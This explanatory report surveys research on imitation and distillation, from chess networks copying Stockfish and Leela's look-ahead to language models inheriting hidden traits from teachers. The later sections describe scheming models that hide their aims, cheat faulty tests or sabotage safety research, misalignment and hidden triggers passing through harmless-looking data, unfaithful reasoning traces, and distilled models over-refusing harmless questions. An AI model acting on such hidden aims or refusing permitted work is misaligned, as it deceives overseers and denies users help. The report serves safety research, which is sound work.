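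The networks had trouble finishing games they were winning. Stockfish's estimate is 100% whenever it finds a forced checkmate, however long, so the estimates gave the network no basis for preferring a shorter one. In one game it could have forced checkmate in three moves but chose a line that took five. It also wasn't committed to that line on the next move, so it could keep switching between winning plans until it drew or even lost. To fix this, the researchers let Stockfish choose among the network's five best moves when the network rated them all above 99% and Stockfish's estimates agreed. The grandmaster rating therefore includes some help from Stockfish in positions the network was already winning.

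A second problem was that the network received only the current board, so it couldn't tell whether a position had occurred before. A chess game is drawn if the same position occurs three times. The researchers added a check for moves that would immediately cause such a draw, but the network still couldn't plan ahead to avoid one.

The largest network also made tactical mistakes. Strong players who reviewed its games found that in most of its losses to other programs, one blunder decided the game. In one game, it gave a high rating to a capture that Stockfish rated as bad, then reversed its evaluation on the next move. Searching a little further ahead might have exposed the mistake. Such blunders may partly explain why its Lichess rating was only 2299 against other programs. But people also tend to resign lost games that a program would continue, and ratings against people and programs may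 not be comparable.

### Unfamiliar positions

If the networks had learned something like Stockfish's search, they should also play well from positions unlike those in the training data. Ruoss and colleagues tried their smallest network on Chess960, a version of chess that starts with the pieces behind the pawns shuffled. Its rating fell from 2054 to 1539.

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) ran more detailed tests in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to copy Stockfish's moves, after removing from the training data every position that could arise only by promoting a pawn, such as one with three white queens. Their network could choose illegal moves during play, which the earlier networks could not.

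| Test positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| More pieces of one kind than a player starts with | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| White has rooks and up to 15 knights | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The network still followed the rules in most of these positions, but it matched Stockfish much less often. The Chess960 figure understates how well it played, because many opening moves are about equally good, and the network's choice was among Stockfish's top ten 88.8% of the time. It failed more clearly in the positions with many knights, where only 13.8% of its moves were in the top ten.

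The results were similar in whole games. In tournaments against five weakened versions of Stockfish, the network came third of six at ordinary chess and fifth at Chess960. It came last at Horde, which it played against a related engine. In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing every pawn, which was never Stockfish's goal in the training data. The network still won 76 of its 250 games as Black, probably because capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too. On Lichess, it was about as strong at Chess960 as at ordinary chess. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings, so the shuffled start hurts both sides.

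These tests show that the network learned the rules more generally than it learned strategy, but they can't show whether it looks ahead. In the earlier study, networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while equally large networks with 2 or 4 layers solved 41% to 55%. This may be a sign of looking ahead, because each layer allows another step of computation, but the network could be using those steps for something else.

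### Looking inside the network

*Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) looked for those steps directly. The researchers studied the network from Leela Chess Zero, an engine that normally combines a network with a search. Its developers trained the network to imitate the results of searches by an earlier version. The researchers switched the search off and examined what the network computed on its own.

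In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, where a pawn has to capture it. White then moves a rook to h4 and gives checkmate. The knight move makes sense only because of the rook move that follows. The network stores a list of numbers, called activations, for each square. If it looks ahead, the activations for h4 should contain information about the rook move and affect whether the network plays the knight move.

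A probe is a small model that tries to read specific information from a network's activations. Probes could predict the player's move after next with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same method on an untrained network. This shows that the information is present, but the network might not use it.

To find out, the researchers ran the network on each puzzle and on a slightly altered version, for example with one piece removed so that the winning move no longer worked. They then copied the activations for a single square from the altered run into the original one. Doing this for the square of the later move, h4 in the example, had an average effect equivalent to cutting the probability of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. The most influential of the squares with no obvious role in the puzzle typically cut it only to about 37%.

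They also found a number in the network that controls how much information passes from the square of the later move to the square of the first. The network has about 1.5 million numbers like it. In over a tenth of the puzzles, setting just this one to zero was enough to cut a 50% probability to 18% or less.

Together these results are strong evidence that the network looks ahead in some positions. It received only the results of its expert's searches, yet it learned to do part of what those searches do. The researchers chose about 22,500 puzzles that this network could solve and a weaker one couldn't, so they don't know how often it looks ahead in ordinary play. They also didn't test whether it compares alternatives, as a search does. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several possible lines and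 uses information from up to seven moves ahead, though this varies greatly between positions.

### Finding the answer and playing something else

Even when look-ahead finds the right move, the network may not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same network would choose if it stopped after each layer. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the network would have chosen the correct move if it had stopped at an earlier layer, but its final choice was a different move.

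The look-ahead was still working in these puzzles. Probes could read the later move with up to 79% accuracy, and interfering with that move's square again reduced the probability of the correct first move. But the last layers favoured safer moves. About 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice, and the network usually replaced the correct move with a quiet one. In the queen sacrifice from the beginning of this report, it might find the forced checkmate and retreat the queen anyway.

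To test this explanation, the researchers adjusted the activations in a late layer so that the network gave less weight to its opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the puzzles that it had failed in this way. On a separate set of 10,000 puzzles, the adjusted network solved 519 that it had missed before but failed 129 that it had solved. Caution probably helps in most games, where sacrifices are much less common than in puzzles.

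Sandmann and colleagues then tested the expert, the kind of search that had produced the network's training data, on each puzzle the network had failed. On average, the search gave 93.1% of its weight to the correct move, so the network wasn't copying the expert's caution. In 77.5% of these puzzles, the network's second-to-last layer was closer to the expert than its final output was.

This comparison was possible because the expert's search is a program that researchers can rerun. When the expert and the imitator are both networks, researchers can look for the parts responsible for a behaviour in each, called circuits, and check whether interfering with them has similar effects. But when the networks differ in size, it is not obvious which parts correspond. A matching circuit also would not guarantee matching behaviour, because another part of the imitator could override it. In thousands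 of these puzzles, Leela's look-ahead finds a checkmate, but another part of the network overrides it and Leela plays a different move.

### Copying written reasoning

Language models seem easier to inspect because many write out their reasoning before they answer. When developers include this text, often called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, in the demonstrations, the student learns to produce explanations like the teacher's.

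Early copies learned little beyond the teacher's style. *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) examined models trained on ChatGPT's output. People who compared the answers rated these imitators highly because they wrote in ChatGPT's fluent, confident style. But their answers were often wrong, and they did no better on standard tests than the models they started from.

By 2025, copying had become much more effective, at least for mathematics and programming. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 17,000 reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 16.7% to 56.7%. Updating fewer than 5% of the model's parameters produced nearly all of this gain.

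Differences in the students and their training data help reconcile the two results. The newer student had already learned a lot of mathematics, and scored 84.8% on an easier test before the extra training. The traces also showed the teacher checking its work, finding mistakes and trying other approaches, while the earlier imitators had mostly copied finished answers. Checking and revising is still a style in a sense, but it helps a model use what it has learned.

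Li and colleagues then damaged the traces to find out what the student was learning from them. They used 4,618 traces from another teacher, QwQ-32B-Preview, and averaged the student's scores on four mathematics tests.

| Traces used for training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 70% of digits replaced at random | 62.0% |
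| All digits replaced at random | 2.7% |
| All reasoning steps in random order | 56.1% |
| All reasoning steps deleted, leaving the written solution | 49.5% |

Two of the four tests have only 30 or 40 questions, so differences of two or three points mean little, but larger ones are more informative. The student gained almost as much from traces with wrong answers as from correct ones, but gained nothing when the steps were in the wrong order. Training on the polished solutions alone made it worse than before. Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of the reasoning matters much more than the content of the individual steps.

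The result with 70% of the digits replaced is weaker evidence for this than it seems. Each replacement is a random digit from 0 to 9, so where the original digit was a 4, the trace still shows a 4 about 37% of the time and each other digit only 7% of the time. A student that learns these frequencies and writes the most probable digit will still write the 4. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, and the frequencies no longer reveal the original digit. This could explain why the score fell so suddenly, and it would mean the student had recovered much of the correct content from the damaged traces.

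### Right answers after irrelevant reasoning

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by using traces with no connection to the question. They trained small language models from scratch to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid. The traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. For each square it might explore, A* adds the number of steps taken so far to an estimate of the number remaining, and it explores the square with the lowest total first. A trace lists these operations, so a program can check each one.

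The researchers trained some models on mazes with their correct paths and search traces. They trained others on the same mazes and paths, but paired each maze with the trace of a search through a different maze. They did this separately for two kinds of maze.

| Type of maze | Training data | Correct paths | Valid traces among these |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without loops | Paths only | 10.0% | No traces |
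| Without loops | Correct traces | 79.9% | 97.7% |
| Without loops | Swapped traces | 83.3% | 0% |
| Scattered walls, loops possible | Correct traces | 56.2% | 81.1% |
| Scattered walls, loops possible | Swapped traces | 89.1% | 0% |

A model trained on swapped traces writes what looks like a careful search that doesn't fit the maze it was given, but it still usually gives a correct path. The search it describes cannot be its reason for choosing that path, yet training on these traces made it far better at solving mazes than a model trained only on the paths.

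Nobody knows exactly why irrelevant traces help. As the researchers swapped a larger share of the traces, accuracy first fell and then recovered, so they suggest that consistency matters more than correctness. The extra text may also let the model do computation that the words don't show.

It is harder to tell whether the models trained on correct traces were finding paths by A*. The 97.7% figure is some evidence that they were, but in a smaller experiment, the share of valid traces among correct answers fell from 87.9% on mazes of familiar difficulty to 51.8% on the hardest ones. If the models had learned the algorithm itself, it should have kept working on longer problems. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correct paths raised the accuracy of the model for mazes with scattered walls from 56.2% to 89.1%, but lowered its share of valid traces from 81.1% to 43.4%.

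One mistake makes a whole trace invalid by this standard, so an invalid trace may still have helped the model find the path. In the experiment with random digits, a student that had learned to write meaningless numbers could hardly solve anything, presumably because its answers depended on those numbers. The text a model writes can therefore affect its answer without accurately describing how the model reached it.

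Researchers call an explanation faithful if it correctly describes what determined the answer. They often test this in large models by adding a hint to the question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. Valmeekam and colleagues review several studies that found explanations unreliable, but point out that judging an explanation usually means interpreting ambiguous prose, by hand or with another model. *Position* (2025) argues that researchers should stop treating such explanations as a record of thought.

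Imitation training rewards the student only for matching the teacher's text, so the reasoning it writes may not reflect how it reached its answer. The teacher's explanation may not have reflected its own reasoning either. A convincing explanation from the student is therefore evidence that it can write like its teacher, but much weaker evidence of why it gave a particular answer.

### Kepler or Newton?

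We can also test what an imitator has learned by giving it a new task that would be easy for anyone who understood the old one. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) does this with planetary orbits. Johannes Kepler could predict where a planet would be by describing the shape of its orbit. Isaac Newton explained the orbits with a law of gravity, in which the force between two bodies is proportional to the product of their masses divided by the square of the distance between them. This law also applies to many problems that Kepler's description doesn't cover.

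Researchers simulated planets using Newton's laws and trained a network to predict their positions. The simulator stands in for the expert, with the network as its copy. The network made accurate predictions, even for solar systems it had never seen. The researchers then trained it further on a few examples of the gravitational force and tested its predictions of the force elsewhere. Those examples should have been enough for a network that relied on Newton's law, but this network's predictions were poor. When the researchers looked for a formula that fitted the predictions, they got a meaningless law of gravity that changed from one set of solar systems to another.

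Their general method, an inductive bias probe, tests how a model extrapolates from a few examples. The researchers first choose a possible description of what the model has learned, such as the position of the pieces in the board game Othello. They then invent many small tasks in which the right answer depends only on that position, train the model briefly on each, and look at its answers to new examples.

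They then make two comparisons. If two different sequences of moves lead to the same position, the model should give the same answer to both. If they lead to different positions, its answers should often differ. Both comparisons are necessary, because a model that gave the same answer to everything would pass the first. The Othello models tended to treat two positions alike if they allowed the same legal moves, even when the pieces were in different places. The models had been trained to predict moves, which often requires knowing only which moves are legal.

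A poor result shows that the model doesn't generalise from these examples in line with the proposed law. The network could still contain the law in some form that brief training fails to bring out. A good result would apply only to the kinds of task the researchers tried, and they must already know the law to invent those tasks. The test is therefore much harder to use on an expert whose reasons nobody knows.

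### Copies simple enough to verify

A developer can also choose an imitator that is easy to check. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) trains a decision tree to imitate a neural network expert. A decision tree chooses an action through a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether the ball is to the left of the paddle. The paper's method, VIPER, is a version of DAgger, in which the imitator acts and the expert provides the action it would have taken.

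For each situation, VIPER also calculates the most points that one wrong action could lose if the expert took over afterwards. In Pong, this loss is small when the ball is far away and large when the ball is about to pass the paddle. A situation with a possible loss of 50 points appears 500 times as often in the training sample as one with a possible loss of 0.1 points. The tree can stay small because it doesn't need to match the expert where a mistake would lose few points. VIPER's trees were about a tenth of the size of DAgger's, with fewer than 1,000 nodes, and matched their experts' perfect scores on three simple tasks.

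Bastani and colleagues set out to prove that the tree would never lose at one of these tasks, a simplified Pong with a single paddle. Five numbers fully describe the game's state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle's position. The researchers wrote the tree and the ball's movement as linear equations and inequalities, then had a program search for any case in which a ball starting in the upper half of the screen fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such case exists, the ball keeps coming back and the tree never loses.

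The program found a case in which the tree would miss the ball, even though the tree had scored perfectly in ordinary play. After the researchers made the paddle slightly longer, the proof succeeded. It covers every allowed starting position and speed, which testing could not do because there are infinitely many.

Their other guarantees were more limited. For a cart that has to balance a pole, they proved that the pole would return to balance from a range of starting positions, but the proof used an approximation of the physics. They had no equations for the original Atari version of Pong, so they couldn't prove that the tree would never lose. They checked only that it was robust, meaning that small changes in its input would not change its action.

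These proofs don't require anyone to understand the tree. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that VIPER's trees can be too large for a person to follow, though a computer can still check them. The tree doesn't need to share its expert's reasons either, because the proof is about what the tree does. But the proofs do need an accurate model of the environment, a description of each situation using quantities like position and speed, and an exact definition of failure. A tree of this size would be far too small to copy a strong chess player, and nobody has an exact definition of a harmful answer from a language model.

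## Does the copy inherit the stronger system's aims and flaws?

A model with unwanted aims can still give harmless answers to nearly every question. If a developer trains a student model on those answers, the student may learn only what they show, such as how to solve equations, because the aims never affected them. Alternatively, the aims may have affected the answers too slightly for anyone to notice, and the student may pick them up along with the mathematics. Experiments since 2025 support each possibility under different conditions.

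### Keeping the ability and dropping the aims

Ryan Greenblatt turned the first guess into a proposal in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* (2025). The developer starts with a powerful model that may be seriously misaligned and a weaker one that almost certainly isn't. The weaker model would typically be the powerful model's base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no reinforcement learning. It imitates the powerful model on a large set of tasks until it has most or all of the same abilities. Greenblatt expects this imitation training to cost far less than the original reinforcement learning did.

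The developer can choose the student's training tasks more freely than the strong model's, because making the strong model required whatever training worked best. Suppose the best programming exercises had faulty tests, and the strong model learned to pass some of them by cheating. This might have turned it into a schemer, a model that hides its real aims while appearing to cooperate. The developer may have been unable to remove the cheating from the original training, because attempts that cheated also taught real skills, and because reinforcement learning tends to find whatever kind of cheating a filter misses. Once the strong model exists, the developer can have it work on any tasks it likes, train it not to cheat on them, and discard any attempts where it still cheats, so that the student is trained on examples of the skill without the cheating.

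Greenblatt calls such techniques "mildly to moderately promising" and describes several ways they could fail. Some bad demonstrations may be too subtle to filter out, such as safety research that the strong model has quietly sabotaged. Even if every demonstration is good, the full set may reveal enough about the strong model for the student to develop a similar internal structure and the same aims. Training any very capable model to behave well may also tend to produce a schemer. Distillation would then produce one too, and Greenblatt considers that case close to hopeless.

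He also hopes, more speculatively, that the student might behave like a mixture of the agents that could have produced the record, since many different aims fit it. A mixture of schemers would not follow a single plan, and some of their plans would be easy to detect. But the student might also reproduce the original schemer exactly.

### Owls in the numbers

Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) showed in *Subliminal Learning* that harmless-looking data can pass a trait from one model to another. They gave a language model a system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation, telling it that it loved owls. They then had it continue lists of numbers and discarded any answer that didn't fit a strict numbers-only format. They trained a copy of the original model on these numbers, without the owl prompt. This copy preferred owls substantially more than did the original model or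 a copy trained on numbers generated without the owl prompt. The same happened with other animals and with trees.

Students also picked up misalignment from their teachers. One teacher had been trained to write insecure code, which can make a model misbehave well beyond coding. It wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only the examples with correct answers and harmless reasoning. A student trained on these examples gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, while students of aligned teachers did not. In another test, students learned misalignment from numbers alone, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

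The researchers tried to find the hidden traits by asking language models to classify the data, giving a model the examples in its prompt, and reading many of the examples themselves. None worked reliably. The version published in *Nature* in April 2026, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, concludes that safety evaluations may have to examine where a model and its training data came from, as well as how the model behaves.

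### Shared starting weights

In these experiments, the trait passed from GPT-4.1 nano to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but not to Qwen2.5, a model from a different company. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 could pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same earlier model.

Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this. Suppose a tiny network has two weights, a and b. Its preference for owls is b, and the number it outputs is a + 2b. Training the teacher to prefer owls raises its b by 0.1, which raises its number by 0.2. The student starts with the teacher's old weights and is trained only to match the new number. Ordinary training changes each weight in proportion to its effect on the number, so one small step might raise a by 0.02 and b by 0.04. This increases the student's preference for owls, even though it was trained only on numbers.

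In general, let δ be the small change that training made to the teacher's weights, and let J be the matrix of how much each output changes with each weight. The teacher's outputs change by Jδ. One small training step towards these outputs changes the student's weights in proportion to JᵀJδ, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The overlap between the student's change and the teacher's is then proportional to

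δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|².

A square can't be negative, so the step never takes the student away from the teacher, whatever the training data is about.

This guarantee doesn't hold if the starting weights differ. If the student's number were a − 2b, learning to write a larger number would lower its b and weaken the student's preference for owls. But the theorem doesn't rule out transfer between different models. It also covers only one small training step, so it can't be used to predict how strong a trait will be after thousands of them.

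### What carries the trait

Teachers with different traits would choose the same token at most positions in an answer. Schrodi and colleagues studied the exceptions, which they call divergence tokens. According to *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026), they found that training on these tokens alone preserved the transfer of traits, while ignoring them weakened it. The newer paper compared each token's probability with and without a prompt for the trait. On average, five tokens accounted for 67% of the total difference in an owl-loving teacher's answers and 71% in a malicious teacher's.

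*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) examines what changes inside the student. A prompt such as "You love cats" shifts the teacher's activations in roughly one direction, and training on the teacher's numbers shifts the student's activations in nearly the same direction. When the researchers undid this shift in the student, over half of its new preference disappeared. When adding an animal's direction to the original model's activations didn't change its stated favourite, as with raccoons and giraffes, the preference didn't pass to a student either. The same direction can mean different things in different models, which would explain why transfer between them is weaker.

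A single direction is probably not the whole explanation. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, passed on skills and conditional behaviour between copies of the same model:

| What the teacher had learned | What the student trained on | Student before | Student after |
|---|---|---|---|
| To count letters, with 95.2% accuracy | Answers to unrelated instructions | 27.3% correct | 59.8% correct |
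| To cheat in every game against a chess engine | Number sequences | Cheated in 10.9% of games | Cheated in 58.3% of games |

The best single direction the researchers could find raised letter-counting accuracy to only 48.8%. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. After training on the teacher's number sequences, the student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. A hidden rule like this is more worrying than a liking for owls, because a tester who never used a woman's name would miss it. All the students showed the skill or behaviour more weakly than their teachers, and the results depended heavily on details of the training.

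### Correct answers to ordinary questions

In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used a more realistic task than training on random numbers. Their students learned from a teacher's correct answers to science and reasoning questions. Tang and Yen made two versions of the teacher, Qwen3-32B, one more willing and one less willing to accept a risk of harm to people to reach its goal. They kept only questions that both versions had answered correctly. Then they tested the students on workplace scenarios in which a model has to choose between its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people.

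The students had different base models from the teacher's. The table shows how often two of them avoided the harm, first after ordinary training and then after training that ignored the divergence tokens.

| Student | Tokens ignored | Cautious teacher | Harm-accepting teacher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 58.7% | 31.0% | 27.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Divergence tokens | 51.3% | 31.7% | 19.6 points |
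| Granite-4.1-8B | None | 51.5% | 28.1% | 23.5 points |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Divergence tokens | 46.3% | 36.8% | 9.5 points |

Only about 2% of the tokens were divergence tokens, and many were ordinary words such as "how" and "rather". Ignoring the same number of other tokens made little difference. But a developer can find divergence tokens only by comparing two teachers with different traits, and someone who suspects a single model of having an unknown aim has nothing to compare it with. Even ignoring the tokens found by this comparison left much of the effect in place.

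A second pair of teachers, made from a Mistral model, influenced their students less, and one student hardly at all. Students did not consistently match their teacher in how often they complied with openly harmful requests, so a developer who tested only for refusals could miss the change. Further safety training that rewarded cautious choices made the students more cautious, but the student of the harm-accepting teacher still avoided harm less often than a student of the original Qwen model.

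### When the student writes the text

In on-policy distillation, the student never sees anything the teacher wrote, so the method might seem safer. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, tested this with misaligned teachers and students that began as the same aligned model. In one experiment with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the teachers gave misaligned answers to 83.3% of the test questions and the original model to 6.7%. The table gives the rates for students trained in three ways.

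| What the student learned from | Varied everyday prompts | Mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| The teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| The teacher's text and all its token probabilities | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Its own text, scored by the teacher | 67.2% | 24.5% |

A filter had removed misaligned answers from the teacher's text. For students that wrote their own text, the researchers repeated the test on another model with a similar filter, and misalignment passed on just as strongly. High scores from the teacher for an occasional bad answer therefore cannot be the whole explanation.

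Mathematics problems passed on much less misalignment, although there were over six times as many of them. Askin and colleagues describe the data as a gate that controls how much of the teacher's behaviour gets through, while the teacher determines what that behaviour is. To separate the two effects, they had one misaligned model write the answers and another score them. When a teacher misaligned on medical tutoring scored its own answers, the student was misaligned on 52.8% of test questions. The figure was 51.7% when the same teacher scored answers from a model misaligned on sports summaries, but 12.8% when the sports model scored the medical model's answers.

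An aligned teacher also had the opposite effect, bringing misaligned students back close to their original behaviour even when the teacher scored text from the misaligned data. In on-policy distillation, checking the teacher is therefore more important than checking the text.

### How more data sharpens the trait

*Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that most demonstrations have used tens of thousands of examples. It treats learning the trait as recovering a weak signal from noisy data. If each example pushes the student very slightly towards the trait and at random in other directions, then over many examples the pushes towards the trait add up while the random ones partly cancel out.

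The results in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) fit this account. With 1,000 examples, a student of a tiger-loving teacher might come to like lions instead, and the teacher's favorite stood out from all the other animals in only 2 of 16 cases. With 40,000 examples, it stood out in 14. The number of different examples mattered, because the trait was weaker when the researchers kept the total amount of training fixed and repeated a smaller set more often.

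They also gave a teacher a malicious system prompt. Its students gave unsafe answers 10.7% of the time after training on 10,000 examples, 23.0% after 20,000 and 33.7% after 40,000, compared with 2.0% for a student of an ordinary teacher. When asked for a wish, the student trained on 10,000 examples answered that it would end poverty, while the one trained on 40,000 answered that it would eliminate laws that restricted it. A developer who tests a small batch of data before using a large one could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

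### Teachers from other models

By October 2026, it was clear that a student can inherit a teacher's traits even if the two don't have the same starting weights. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) used small models whose training histories could be varied one part at a time. Students were trained on number sequences from teachers that favored a particular animal. The study counted how often a student gave that animal a higher probability than any student in the control group.

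| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase among these |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

Students would rarely beat every control by chance, so even the lower rates are good evidence of some transfer. But transfer between different models is much weaker than between copies of the same model. The strongest results between different Pythia models also often came from long training that made the students worse at ordinary text. The gap between the two kinds of transfer was smaller for OLMo models, where the median increase was 9.6 points with the same model and 2.5 points with different starting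 weights and training data.

On-policy distillation largely removed the advantage of a shared base model. A liking for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs, and in 13 pairs the student learned more from the other model than from a teacher made from its own base model. One reason may be that the teacher's probabilities cover animal names even where nobody would mention an animal. In a related test, leaving out these names greatly reduced the transfer.

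*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the training questions cover a broad range of subjects. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) found that transfer often weakened or vanished when the student's system prompt in testing differed from the one in training. LoRA saves computation by training only a small set of added weights, but Tang and colleagues also found transfer when they trained all of a model's weights. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that traits mostly fade or hold steady when models learn from one another over several generations.

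Transfer from text is therefore strongest when the two models are closely related, the examples are numerous and varied, and the student can easily represent the trait. Nobody can yet reliably predict how strong it will be for a new pair of models. Much of the evidence concerns preferences for animals, and *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out that a student of an owl-loving teacher may have learned to think of owls without learning to like them. This objection applies less to the experiments with misaligned teachers.

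These results are a problem for Greenblatt's proposal. A strong model's own base model is an attractive student because it takes little compute to train and probably has no dangerous aims of its own. But it is also the model most closely related to the strong model, so it is probably the student most likely to pick up the strong model's traits from harmless text.

### Abilities a fresh copy doesn't regain

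A student that starts from random weights can end up without much of what its teacher learned. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, using unlearning, which is training meant to remove an ability. Unlearning usually only suppresses the ability, and a little further training brings it back.

Their first experiment compared models that behaved alike but had different histories. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model and a new model with random starting weights to imitate the oracle, until each gave almost the same probabilities as the oracle on both languages. When they gave all three models 500 steps of training on Korean, the formerly bilingual model quickly recovered its Korean, while the new model learned it about as slowly as the oracle. The results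 were similar for arithmetic, where they tried to keep addition and subtraction and remove multiplication and division.

In practice, a developer has no oracle, so the researchers suppressed the unwanted ability by ordinary unlearning and trained a fresh student to imitate the resulting model. Although the teacher still had the hidden ability, the student relearned it much more slowly than the teacher did, in some cases nearly as slowly as a model that had never seen the material.

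Training from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the suppressed model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

(1 − α) × (suppressed weights) + αβ × (random noise),

where α controls how much of the old model to remove and β the strength of the noise. With α = 0 the model is unchanged, and with α and β both equal to 1 it is completely random. More damage made the ability harder to recover but also made the repair more expensive. At its strongest, the method worked as well as retraining on perfectly filtered data, at 60% to 80% of the computing cost. It was less impressive on Gemma-2-2B, a larger model, when the aim was to remove knowledge relevant to biological weapons and cyberattacks. The ability became harder to recover, but the model's score on a test of general knowledge fell by about 5%, and other methods achieved a similar balance.

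This paper's results are compatible with those of the owl experiments. The owl student began with the teacher's original weights, so a slight change in the teacher's outputs could move it in the same direction. The fresh student in the unlearning experiments didn't share its teacher's starting weights, and the teacher rarely displayed the suppressed ability. Knowing Korean also takes far more information than liking owls. A student might therefore inherit a simple disposition, such as a willingness to accept harm, even if it fails to inherit a hidden skill. The unlearning experiments didn't test for dispositions.

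### Mathematics without the animal

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (Prasanna, Tay and Westover, 2026) tested whether a developer can pass on an ability while blocking a trait. The teacher, Qwen3-30B, was better at mathematics than the student, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. A system prompt gave the teacher a favourite animal, which stood in for misalignment. The training data was 60% ordinary conversation and 40% olympiad mathematics, and a filter removed every answer that mentioned the animal or used related words.

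The table gives the average results for owls, wolves and elephants.

| Training data | Student names the animal | Mathematics problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| 16,000 examples, each used once | 34% | 77% |
| 1,000 examples, each used 16 times | 2% | About the same |
| Questions reworded by the student model | 22% | 78% |
| Answers reworded in short sections | 11% | 73% |
| Answers reworded all at once | 5% | 53% |

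Repeating fewer examples gave the best result in the table, which fits the finding that different examples matter more than repeated ones. The method works because each solution shows the mathematics openly, while the love of the animal appears only as a faint pattern across many answers. Telling the student during training that it loved the animal also worked, because its usual preferences then had to change less. But the instruction had to name the trait, so a developer who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't use this approach.

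The remedy may be hard to apply to the models Greenblatt has in mind. He expects that passing on all the abilities of a very capable model could take a huge number of demonstrations, and repeating a thousand of them wouldn't be enough. The remedy may also depend on training from text, because Tang and colleagues got about 90% of the usual transfer in their on-policy experiments from a few hundred distinct texts, each used many times. In the mathematics experiment, the trait came mainly from the conversations, because the mathematics alone passed on too little of it to study. An aim that affected how the teacher did mathematics might be harder to separate from mathematical skill.

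### Lost safeguards

Developers also want the copy to keep some traits, such as refusing dangerous requests and taking care with private information. A student can lose these even if its teacher has them. For instance, a company that copies a rival's model through its public interface might collect only answers about mathematics and code, which would contain few refusals for the student to learn from.

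*Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared models distilled from stronger reasoning models with ordinary instruction-following models of the same kind. The models had 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

| Measure | Ordinary models | Distilled models |
|---|---|---|
| Stereotyped answers to neutral prompts | 4.9% | 10.5% |
| Stereotyped answers under general pressure to be biased | 1.8% | 8.8% |
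| Refusals of harmless moral questions | 0.5% | 32.0% |
| Refusals of questions about events after training | 24.5% | 8.2% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of leaking | 96.5% | 49.7% |
| Leaks of personal data after examples of refusing | 22.4% | 5.1% |

The distilled models were more biased but better at protecting privacy. They refused many questions they should have answered, but rarely declined questions about events too recent for them to know about. In a separate test with prompts designed to elicit harmful answers, the safety score fell from 80% to 20%. The comparison doesn't include the teachers, so it can't show which of these changes the students inherited and which came from the extra training.

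Even copying a safer model's refusals can make a model less safe. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three smaller models on the responses of OpenAI's o1-mini to about 28,000 harmful prompts in ten languages. On a different set of harmful prompts, o1-mini gave unsafe answers 3.1% of the time. After training, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Gemma-2-2B and from 5.7% to 8.3% for Qwen3-8B. It also rose from 12.5% to 13.9% for Llama-3-8B, but that increase could have been chance.

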